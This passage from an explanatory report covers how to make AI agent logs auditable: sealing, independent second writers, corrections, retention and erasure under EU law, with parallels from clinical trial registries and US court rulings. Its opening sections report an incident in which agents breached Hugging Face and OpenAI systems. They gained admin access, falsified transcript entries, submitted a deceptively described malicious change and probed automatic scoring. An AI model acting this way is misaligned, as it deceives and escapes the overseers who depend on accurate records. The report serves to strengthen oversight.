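
OpenAI also supplied the transcripts. METR first worked with about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could miss agents that had prepared the attack without carrying it out. After METR pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI used a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

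The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct with the time and computing power available. METR estimated these times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The timeline is probably good enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first. A harness that records the time of each entry avoids this problem.

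METR saw no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts, but it relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had. It checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the actions that had written each message. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because the agents' environments had been reset.

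This comparison ran in one direction, with the message board as the ledger. But the board was also on OpenAI's systems, and agents had communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages agents had sent through the same internal service. METR thought this plausible but didn't investigate it carefully.

By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board, so they may have altered it before OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR thought significant changes were unlikely but couldn't rule them out. A hash deposited with an outsider on July 13, when the attack ended, would have let METR check whether the entries from the attack had changed in the following week.

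METR estimated that agents had falsified some of the content in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Sealing the records at the end of those runs would have preserved the false entries, as happened in the aider experiment.

### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This appears to conflict with METR's finding of false entries in the transcripts it received, but both could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs. However, METR guessed that a model grading the agents' conduct would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. An outsider would need to know which system wrote each log to resolve the disagreement.

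The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI likewise described them as looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, since many already believed that their tasks were impossible. METR's explanation deserves more weight because METR had access to the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked when it published its timeline. But a second writer can't confirm a motive, since Hugging Face's logs can show which files an agent opened but not why.

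The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. The reviewing agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case in which a reviewing agent had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

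### Collusion, blind spots and privacy

A second writer might collude with the audited party. In the email case, different teams keep the agent's log, the approvals and the gateway's log, but all work for the same firm. That arrangement can expose a dishonest agent or team, but it offers much less protection if the firm's management wants to deceive a regulator.

Dai and colleagues faced the same problem, because whoever ran their sandbox could have rewritten the ledger. So they asked the model's provider for its stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A retailer that rents a model could offer an auditor the same check, if the provider keeps copies and agrees to release them. This check would not have worked for OpenAI's tests in July, because OpenAI was both the operator and the provider.

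Sealing makes collusion harder but can't prevent it. If the bank deposits a hash of its list on day one, nobody at the bank can remove three requests for the manager on day three without leaving evidence. The two would have had to agree on a false story before the bank sealed its list, when the manager might not have known there would be a dispute. A second writer's record therefore needs an early seal as much as the agent's own does.

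Each second writer also records only part of a run. The bank receives refund requests but has no record of a tool call that the harness rejected. A log of messages to the model would show the rejected call, but it couldn't confirm a payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that operators name a second writer for each type of consequential action and compare the records routinely. For the refund agent, the second writers could be the bank for payments, the mail gateway for emails and the order database for order changes, provided that the team running the agent can't edit any of their logs.

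The drawback is that more people hold sensitive data. To check every message, a ledger has to contain roughly as much text as the agent's record, including anything customers wrote in their complaints. Dai and colleagues calculated that their ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, or 2.78 times as much without optimisation. The storage is cheap, but a second full copy is another target for thieves and another file the operator has to find when a customer asks it to delete their data.

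A narrower record reduces this risk. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests that a second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can read them and for how long. The mail gateway in its example logs a hash of each attachment instead of the attachment. For the refund dispute, the bank needs only the payment ID, the amount and the time. But an auditor can't later answer a question nobody anticipated, such as whether the agent was rude to a customer.

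Even reading such records can expose secrets. Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open-weight model on its own machines after commercial models refused to process the attack commands. It noted that running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

### Could attested hardware replace the second writer?

Attested hardware is another defence against a dishonest operator. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner normally can't read or change. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program it loaded. If the retailer ran a published version of its harness this way, an auditor could compare that hash with the published version's to confirm that the retailer hadn't substituted a version that skips large payments. The protected area could also hold the key that signs the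 log, so the manager couldn't sign an edited copy.

An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program keeps good records. An attested copy of SWE-agent would have dropped the same tool calls, because the researchers were already running the official version. The protected program also can't verify that data from outside is true. If the retailer's order system sends it a false order, it will record that order exactly as received.

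The auditor also has to trust the company that made the processor and assume that nobody has stolen its signing keys. Researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors. An attestation covers only the program that produced it, so the retailer could run another agent on an ordinary machine and never mention it. The bank's list would still show any refunds that agent requested.

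## Has fixing plans and reasons in advance exposed changed stories in medicine and law?

The bank's list can expose the manager's false count only if somebody checks it and then acts on the result. Medicine and law have decades of experience with both steps, because researchers register plans for clinical trials and American government agencies have to defend their decisions with the reasons they originally gave. Outsiders have used registered plans to find hundreds of undeclared changes in published trials, but in the most detailed test, journals formally corrected almost none of them. Courts have a stronger remedy, since a judge can refuse to consider a reason that came too late.

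### Why trials have registries

A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as survival, pain and days in hospital. Researchers judge the treatment mainly by one or two primary outcomes and call the rest secondary. If they choose the primary outcomes after seeing the results, they can pick ones that make the treatment look good. Suppose a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

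A trial registry is a public database where researchers record their planned outcomes, with a date, before the trial starts. Anyone can later compare the entry with the published article. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the forms of outcome switching this comparison can reveal. Researchers may leave out a registered primary outcome, add a new one, swap a primary outcome with a secondary one, or change when they measure the primary outcome.

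Changing an outcome isn't misconduct in itself, since the original plan may have been impractical or wrong. CONSORT, a reporting standard that 585 journals endorse, allows changes if the article declares and explains them. An undeclared change misleads readers into thinking that the researchers had planned the reported test all along.

### COMPare: 67 trials and 58 letters

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, a researcher listed the outcomes planned before the trial began and looked for them in the article. The list came from the protocol (the detailed plan for the trial) if a suitable version was public, and otherwise from the registry entry. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. Checking each trial took between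 one and seven hours.

The articles omitted 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. The team sent the journal a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared changes.

| Journal | Trials | Trials missing a primary outcome | New outcomes added without notice | Letters sent | Letters published |
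|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 2 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 4 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 1 | 63 | 20 | 0 |
| All journals | 67 | 13 | 365 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, by which time many readers had probably stopped paying attention. Across all 58 trials, the journals issued two formal corrections, one of which only changed a statement about data sharing.

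CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply. It said any interested reader could compare the documents, and blamed a lack of space for the missing outcomes. That explanation is hard to accept because its 22 articles included 63 undeclared new outcomes. *JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries more a matter for the people who run the registries. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planning outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans can be flawed, but CONSORT already allows for flawed plans.

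The comparison also takes expertise. The *New England Journal of Medicine* alleged nine errors in the team's work on two trials, but Goldacre and colleagues concluded that all nine allegations were wrong. In one case, the editors had confused a measurement taken four weeks after treatment with one taken during the fourth week of treatment. The team learned of two genuine errors of its own among 756 discrepancies.

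Five prestigious journals over six weeks make a narrow sample, but broader studies have found the same problem. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) examined 559 randomly selected trials. It could not compare 170 of them with an earlier plan, because their researchers had never registered the trial, had registered it after it ended, or had not clearly described a primary outcome. At least one primary outcome had changed in 130 of the other 389 trials.

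We can't tell from these counts why researchers made the changes. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had looked at the effect of switching. Switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. That is reason to suspect the practice, but it isn't proof against any particular team.

Most peer reviewers don't seem to compare an article with the trial's registry entry before publication, when the comparison would be most useful. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) reports a survey in which 676 respondents had recently reviewed an article about a trial for a journal. Only 232 of them had looked at the registry. Of those, 206 said they had mentioned discrepancies in their comments and 46 had advised the editors against accepting the article. The survey is old and relies on what reviewers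 remembered.

### When the registered version changes too

Researchers can edit a registry entry after the trial begins. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, keeps the earlier versions, but readers have to know to open them. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) examined 122 drug trials and found that primary outcomes changed in 87 between the first and last registry versions, but in only 9 between the last version and the article. Comparing the article with only the latest entry would therefore have revealed very few changes. Many of the earlier edits may have been reasonable, since the pandemic was moving fast.

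*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (2026) reports changes whose timing is harder to excuse. Of 51 trials with substantive changes to their outcomes, 31 recorded the change after they finished collecting data for the primary outcome, and another 19 recorded it after publication. In 46 of the 51, neither the registry nor the article disclosed the change.

An operator could do the same by quietly revising an agent's task description after a bad run. An auditor therefore needs the first version and the date of every later one, and an outside party should hold a hash of each version.

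### Badges for plans that nobody had checked

Psychologists use a similar method called preregistration, in which they deposit a study plan with a third party before seeing the data. The journal *Psychological Science* puts a badge on articles that have such a plan. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 23 articles that received the badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Together, the articles had 38 plans.

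The researchers had to set aside 11 plans. For four of these, they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. Of the 27 studies they could check, two followed the plan and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

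The researchers counted small deviations as well as large ones, so 24 out of 27 doesn't mean that 24 findings were unreliable. One team disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of 80 because it recruited one by mistake. But the journal did not review the plans, so the badge showed only that a plan existed. A valid hash on an agent's log could mislead readers in the same way if they took it to mean that someone had compared the log with the operator's account.

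### Has registration improved reporting?

The evidence that registration itself improves reporting is weak. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) reviewed 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. A single primary outcome was clear in 62% of trials registered in advance, 55% of those registered late and 31% of those never registered. Trials registered in advance were larger and more often involved several hospitals, so better-resourced teams may explain much of the difference. Even among trials registered in advance, only 4 of 13 reported the single primary outcome they had originally registered.

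Goldacre and colleagues likewise saw little sign of a strong improvement since 2005, when leading journals began refusing unregistered trials. Explanations for changes remain uncommon elsewhere in health research. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (2026) compared plans with reports in 42 studies that tracked the effects of health measures over time. The researchers who ran those studies had explained the change for 56 of the 202 outcomes that differed. Fixed plans have made changed stories much easier to find and count, but they don't seem to have stopped the changes.

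### Judging a decision on its original reasons

American courts apply a stricter rule to government agencies, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission, which regulates financial markets, was overseeing the reorganisation of a utility company whose managers had bought shares while the plans were pending. It refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, citing principles it believed courts had already established.

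The Court found that courts had established no such principles. The Commission then argued that its own experience with reorganisations justified the order. The Court would not consider this argument, because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the decision. Appeal courts normally uphold a lower court's correct result even if the judge gave the wrong reason. But Congress had given this policy choice to the agency, so the Court could not make it for the agency.

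The Commission reconsidered the case, justified the same result by citing its experience and the purposes of the law, and won when the dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947. An agency that breaks the rule therefore has to decide again but may reach the same result.

The difference between explaining an old reason and adding a new one was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme under which about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children were protected from deportation and could apply for permission to work. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the programme, and the only reason she gave was that it was unlawful. A lower court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide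 a fuller one.

Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a new memo with three reasons:

1. The programme was unlawful.
2. Its legality was at least doubtful, and the department should avoid doubtful policies.
3. There were policy reasons to end it, such as a preference for leaving this kind of relief to Congress.

The Court explained that the department could either elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision, with new reasons and all the required procedures. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so only her first reason could count. Even her second reason, legal doubt, was new, because an agency may decide to accept such doubt but would presumably have to act on a finding of illegality.

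The Court then judged the decision by the reasons in Duke's memo and set it aside by five votes to four, because Duke had not considered whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the programme. The department could still try again to end the programme.

Justice Kavanaugh objected that demanding a new decision was a useless formality and that the rule should restrict only what lawyers argue in court, not what agency heads write. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". When the reasons are fixed, the public can respond to the real decision, and challengers don't have to answer a new argument each time they defeat an old one. Wolfman (2021), in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, mostly agrees with commentators who see the ruling as an application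 of settled law.

The comparison happened in this case because the challengers had a strong incentive to look for new arguments and the judges had to rule on them. The trial researchers' critics had nobody who was required to rule, and the editors who received their letters were judging complaints about their own journals. Still, a few leading cases can't show how often agencies get away with changed reasons. The rule also doesn't guarantee sincerity, since an official who expects a lawsuit can record a convenient reason at the start.

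### A complete record can still be false

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, draws on this body of law to ask what a record of a decision should contain. He separates four properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Conformance:** software can confirm that the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with one another.
- **Adequacy:** the answers are specific enough for a reader to understand, check and challenge the decision.
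- **Fidelity:** the record is true.
- **Merits:** the decision was right.

Brandes tested the differences on invented records. In one, a reviewer had settled a disagreement about how to label an item in a dataset. Brandes changed the dissenting vote to agreement and described the decision as unanimous. The false record was convincing and passed all four of his automatic checks. Only a comparison with the labelling platform's log could have exposed it. Another record truthfully described a decision that wrongly applied a rule to an event that happened too early. It also passed the checks, but a reader could find the mistake from the dates in the record.

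Real records can fail in simpler ways. Online platforms in the EU must explain why they remove or restrict content. Brandes examined 25 of these explanations, with a language model doing the first assessment. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own proposed standard for agent records, which "buys legibility, not truthfulness".

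Brandes treats timing as part of fidelity. A reason written down later may be accurate, but the reader can't tell it from a rationalisation, because an honest official and a dishonest one could write the same words. His software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but it relies on the date in the record, which the writer can falsify. Anchoring solves this part of the problem, because if an outside party received the hash of a reason before the agent acted, nobody can have invented that reason in response to the result.

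### How people behave once records matter

People may also change what they write when they know others will judge them by it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful and thorough.

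But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some of this had innocent causes, such as a lack of technical skill. In the most serious account, a respondent described people making mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

Brandes overstates the survey in citing it as showing that some respondents described colleagues falsifying records. Chappidi and colleagues list falsification among the things people may do, and the mass changes are one person's account, not a measure of how common this is. The respondents, whom the researchers recruited and paid through an online platform, were also describing other people's behaviour from memory.

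The account does show that an auditor should check a log's seal during the audit, by comparing the outside hash with the exact copy they receive. If employees alter the log for the audit and restore it afterwards, its hash will match both before and after. Only 11% of respondents said an outside organisation had ever questioned their records, so many organisations may have little reason to expect such a check.

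### What carries over to AI agents

A registered trial plan sets out in advance what will count as success. Even a perfect log of an agent's actions doesn't do that, so the retailer needs a plan as well as a log. Before the run, it could deposit a statement that the job succeeds only if all 40 customers have their money within 10 business days. The manager then couldn't switch the measure to "requests sent" after three refunds failed.

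Checking a refund log should be much easier than checking a clinical trial, since a program can match the log with the bank's list in seconds. Checking tasks such as code review or report writing is more like checking a trial, because someone has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. A vague instruction would cause the same trouble as the psychologists' incomplete plans.

Agents also revise their plans far more often than trial researchers do, sometimes several times in one run and often for good reasons. The harness can log each new plan before the agent acts on it and keep the old ones. This removes one weakness of the medical system, which relied on researchers remembering and being willing to declare their own changes.

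The legal rule is harder to copy, because a log doesn't prevent anyone from giving a new reason later. Suppose the agent rejects a customer's refund request because the return deadline has passed. The customer proves that it hadn't, and the retailer now says that it suspected fraud. The log can show that nobody mentioned fraud at the time, but someone with authority over the dispute has to decide that the late reason doesn't count. Under a rule like the one for agencies, the retailer could explain how it had calculated the deadline, but to rely on fraud it would have to make a new decision and give the customer a chance to answer. The rule should restrict new reasons but not new facts about what happened, such as a rejection notice that arrives from the bank the next day.

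Even a reason logged on time may not be what caused the agent's action, since a language model can give a plausible but inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. Holding the retailer to that reason still gives the customer a fixed claim to contest. The retailer should commit to the rule before any dispute and let someone outside the company apply it. Otherwise it could drop the rule when it became inconvenient, as the medical journals did with a standard they were publicly listed as endorsing.

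## When should a closed record be corrected, reopened or deleted?

A rule that prevents the retailer from changing its original reasons could also prevent it from correcting its early mistakes. Later evidence can change what people conclude about a run, so they need a way to correct their conclusions without altering the log. They can do this with dated additions, but these don't help a customer who wants personal details deleted. EU law requires operators to keep some AI logs for a minimum time, but it doesn't define when a record is finished.

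### The case against closing a record firmly

Early findings about an incident are often incomplete. Hugging Face couldn't at first name the model behind the July 2026 attack, METR started with under a quarter of the transcripts it eventually received, and Symantec's first count of improper certificates was far too low. Anyone who closed these inquiries then would have missed important evidence.

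Sealing a record may also make its mistakes seem more authoritative. If the refund agent wrongly noted that customers had been paid, a busy reader might take "signature verified" to mean that the notes were true. This argument rests more on plausibility than on measurement, but the badges in *Psychological Science* show that documents can carry an official mark even though nobody has checked them. A later correction also has to reach everyone who copied the original.

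Once a case is closed, no one has to keep investigating it. The retailer may reassign the reviewer and discard the supporting files while a customer is still waiting for a refund and doesn't know that anything is wrong. An operator that expects bad news therefore has a reason to close the case early.

Frozen logs also threaten people's privacy. A refund log may contain names, addresses, payment details and the reason a customer returned a medical product. The longer the log is stored, the more time thieves have to steal its contents, but deleting an entry breaks an ordinary hash chain.

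The first three objections are strong reasons to keep an inquiry open, but an operator can do that and still freeze the log. In all three cases, investigators improved their conclusions by finding more records and didn't need to alter old ones. The privacy objection is harder to answer because it applies to the frozen log itself.

### Telling a new reading from a reframing

An honest reinterpretation adds dated evidence and keeps the earlier version visible. For example, the retailer could write on day five, "Our agent reported on day one that all 40 refunds were issued. The bank rejected three on day two, so 37 customers have their money." The manager's statement that the agent requested only 37 refunds uses the same number but replaces the earlier account without mentioning it.

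An auditor can sometimes reinterpret a record without new evidence. For example, they might reread the log on day six and notice that two requests were for the same order. They should then cite the two entries so that others can check them.

An account can follow this form and still be dishonest. The retailer could add ten genuine thank-you messages from customers and leave out the three complaints. Readers can still compare the addition with the original log, and the bank or the customers can supply what is missing.

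### The accounting rule on late news

Accountants regularly have to decide whether late news should change an earlier result. Their rule is in *International Accounting Standard 10 Events after the Reporting Period* (IAS 10), from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes rules for company accounts.

Suppose a company's financial year ends on December 31 and its board approves the accounts on March 18. IAS 10 sorts the events between those dates into two kinds:

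- **Adjusting events** give evidence about conditions that already existed on December 31. The company changes its figures. For example, if a customer goes bankrupt in January, this usually confirms that the customer was already in financial trouble in December.
- **Non-adjusting events** reflect conditions that arose later. The company leaves its figures alone. If a fire destroys a major factory in January, the company describes the fire in a note and estimates the cost, or states that it can't make an estimate.

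The discovery of a fraud or error that makes the accounts incorrect is an adjusting event.

If we apply the rule to the refund run, 14:20 on day one corresponds to the end of the year, and 17:05 on day two corresponds to the retailer's approval of its statement of results. The statement gives the number of requests that were payable at 14:20, meaning that the account was open and the details were correct. The bank might explain its three rejections as follows.

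| Rejected request | Bank's explanation | When the problem arose | Effect on the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 17 | The customer closed the account a month earlier | Before 14:20 | Count the request as not payable |
| Request 23 | The request gave the wrong account number | Before 14:20 | Count the request as not payable |
| Request 36 | The customer closed the account on the morning of day two | After 14:20 | Keep the request as payable and add a note |

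The statement would list 40 requests sent, 38 payable at 14:20 and 37 customers repaid by 17:00 on day two. How the retailer classifies the three rejections doesn't change the last figure, but it affects how a reviewer judges the agent. If the agent entered the wrong account number, describing all three as later bank problems would hide its mistake. Blaming the agent for all three would hold it responsible for something a customer did the next morning.

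The rule leaves room for judgement, so a manager who wants good figures may describe every piece of bad news as a new condition. The bank's dated explanation is better evidence than the manager's opinion. The rule applies only to the retailer's statement, so the log should still show request 23 exactly as the agent sent it.

IAS 10 requires a company to disclose when its accounts were approved and who approved them, because the accounts don't reflect anything that happened afterward. If the owners or anyone else can amend the accounts after their release, the company must disclose that too. A statement that the record of an agent's run is closed should likewise include when it was closed, who closed it, and whether an administrator can reopen it.

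When an error is found after the accounts are approved, a separate standard, IAS 8, generally requires the company to restate the old figures in its next accounts. The rules for reissued accounts are less settled. In 2013 the IASB's interpretations committee received a question about accounts that some countries require companies to reissue without reflecting most later events. It noted that IAS 10 doesn't cover how to present them and declined to take up the matter. An operator can avoid this confusion by giving each version of its statement its own cutoff time.

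### Adding corrections without overwriting

An append-only correction is a new entry that identifies an old one and leaves it in place. The refund log has 42 entries, and entry 41 is the agent's report that it issued all 40 refunds. A correction on day three could contain:

1. The time of the correction and the name of its author.
2. The hash of entry 41 and the words in dispute.
3. The corrected statement, that the bank rejected requests 17, 23 and 36 and paid the other 37.
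4. Hashes of the bank's three rejection notices.
5. The reason for the change, which is that the notices arrived after the log closed.

The retailer should put the correction in a new record that contains the hash of the old closing entry, and seal the new record straight away. The old log still passes verification, and its count of 42 entries remains correct. If the correction is wrong, the retailer can correct it in the same way. This method also works when the harness caused the error, for instance because its clock was an hour slow.

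A long series of corrections is hard to read, so the operator can instead publish a superseding version, which is a complete new statement with a version number and the hash of the previous version. Similarly, Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete first report of a serious incident and a complete one later.

When a new version supersedes a closed record, someone who holds version 1 can't tell from it that version 2 exists. A public list of versions would solve this for readers who check it. Readers of version 2 also need to see what changed, so the current version should list its changes at the top.

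### Who may reopen a result, and on what grounds

Anyone with relevant evidence, including the bank and the customers, should be able to submit a dated addition to the record. But someone outside the team that ran the agent should decide whether to reopen the case and change the official result. If the manager alone could decide, the manager could ignore bad news and keep reopening the case until a favourable result appeared.

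EU law offers a model for the grounds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments to comply with the law. The AI Office can make them binding and end the case, but may reopen it, on request or on its own initiative, for any of three reasons:

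- The facts behind the decision have materially changed.
- The company has broken its commitments.
- The company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The third ground is especially useful for agent records. If the retailer got a clean result by handing over a log with three requests missing, that result shouldn't protect the retailer once the bank's list reveals the gap. A challenge period can reasonably end routine objections, but proof of a false record should reopen the result even after the period ends. An operator can't use any of the three grounds just because it has thought of a better explanation.

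The AI Office must publish these decisions, so outsiders can learn how a case ended. It can also close a case after finding no violation, and the amendment lists no grounds for reopening such a case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act deal directly with logs from high-risk systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or credit scoring.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | What it says about an ending |
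|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or have it developed | The system can record events automatically over its lifetime | Remote biometric identification systems must log the start and end of each use |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months | Nothing |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months | Nothing |

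None of these articles defines when a record is closed, requires a closing entry or forbids later changes. The biometric rule comes nearest because it requires a record of when a use ended, but it doesn't require anyone to freeze the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

Articles 19 and 26 don't state when the six months begin. This hardly matters for a 20-minute run. But if an agent runs for a year and the operator counts six months from each entry, the operator could delete the first entries while the agent is still working. Counting from the end of the run would avoid this, but then the operator has to decide when the run ended.

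The July 2026 amendment delayed these three articles without changing their text. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the retailer would need reasons other than these articles to keep a good log.

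Six months is short compared with the five years that the AI Office generally has to impose fines after a violation, or after a continuing violation ends. A provider could delete its logs after six months, if that period suited the system's purpose, and the AI Office could open a case two years later. The European Union partly addressed this by letting the AI Office order a company to retain the data and documents needed to assess compliance. The order helps only if it arrives before the company deletes them, and it applies only to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

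### Unfinished logging standards

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. The EU presumes that a company complies with a requirement of the AI Act if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has officially listed for that requirement. As of October 2026, only one such standard was available for the AI Act, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

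Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model. The European one, prEN 18229-1, connects this technical work to the AI Act, as Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture*.

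The European draft is in the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN sent it out for comment in May 2026 and expects to publish it on May 30, 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. Its table of contents lists clauses on storage, retention, protection and privacy, but none on closing a log.

Under the draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This addresses the worry about closing too early better than a fixed six months does, though nobody can know in advance how long the logs will be needed. "Harm" here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so a missing $50 refund would probably not qualify.

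CEN's definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a harness could log the fact that a bank confirmation never arrived. The draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, but a hash chain can show only that nobody has changed the entries. A buyer who reads that a log "has integrity" should therefore ask which meaning the seller intends.

The logging standard may itself need a superseding version soon. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure to speed up AI standards by skipping the final vote if the comment stage goes well. The committees would address any comments in the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, its first edition could appear with known objections unresolved.

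### The right to erasure

If the retailer sells to people in the EU, its logs also come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Customers can ask the retailer to erase their personal data in several situations, such as when it no longer needs the data for the original purpose. The retailer also must not keep identifiable data longer than necessary, even if nobody complains.

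The right has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The six-month minimum in the AI Act can therefore justify keeping a high-risk system's logs, but it doesn't justify keeping every detail forever. To keep details for longer, the retailer would need another reason, such as a dispute with the three customers who are still waiting for their money, and that reason would last only until the dispute ended.

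The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by a supplementary statement. An append-only log can easily accept such a statement. It is less clear whether an added correction is enough when the original entry is false and remains readable.

### Deleting data by destroying a key

Operators can make part of a sealed log unreadable without breaking the seal. The method, often called crypto-shredding, has four steps:

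1. The harness encrypts each customer's details with a key that it uses only for that customer.
2. It writes the encrypted text into the log, and the hash chain covers that text.
3. It stores the keys in a separate system.
4. When the retailer has to delete a customer's details, it destroys that customer's key and every copy of it.

The encrypted text doesn't change, so every hash still matches. If the payment ID, amount and time are outside the encrypted part, an auditor can still count 40 requests. But the bank can link a payment ID to a person, so these fields may be personal data too. Agents also write freely about customers in their notes and reports, and the harness would have to recognise and encrypt those passages.

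The GDPR neither defines erasure nor mentions destroying encryption keys, so it is unclear whether this method counts as erasure. A retailer can argue that the data are no longer personal, because nobody can practically read the text without the key and the GDPR's test covers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. A regulator could answer that the encrypted text still exists, that a backup may contain a forgotten copy of the key, and that someone may eventually break the encryption.

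The retailer would be in a stronger position if it could delete the encrypted text as well. If it designs the chain so that each link covers a hash of the entry's content instead of the content itself, it can delete the content and keep the hash, and the chain will still pass verification. This works on the retailer's own storage but not on a public blockchain, where nobody can reliably delete anything. Operators should keep customers' details off public blockchains, even in encrypted form.

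A hash can also reveal personal data if the possible contents are few enough to guess. Suppose an entry contains only a customer's name and a refund in whole dollars. With 100,000 customers and refunds of up to $500, there are 50 million possible entries, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. When the retailer deletes an entry, it also has to destroy that number.

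Deletion gives a dishonest manager another way to hide evidence. Someone who can't remove three requests without breaking the chain could destroy three keys and blame privacy law. The retailer should require a second person to approve each deletion, and suspend deletions that would affect an open dispute. It should also log the date, the legal reason and the affected entries, without naming the customer.
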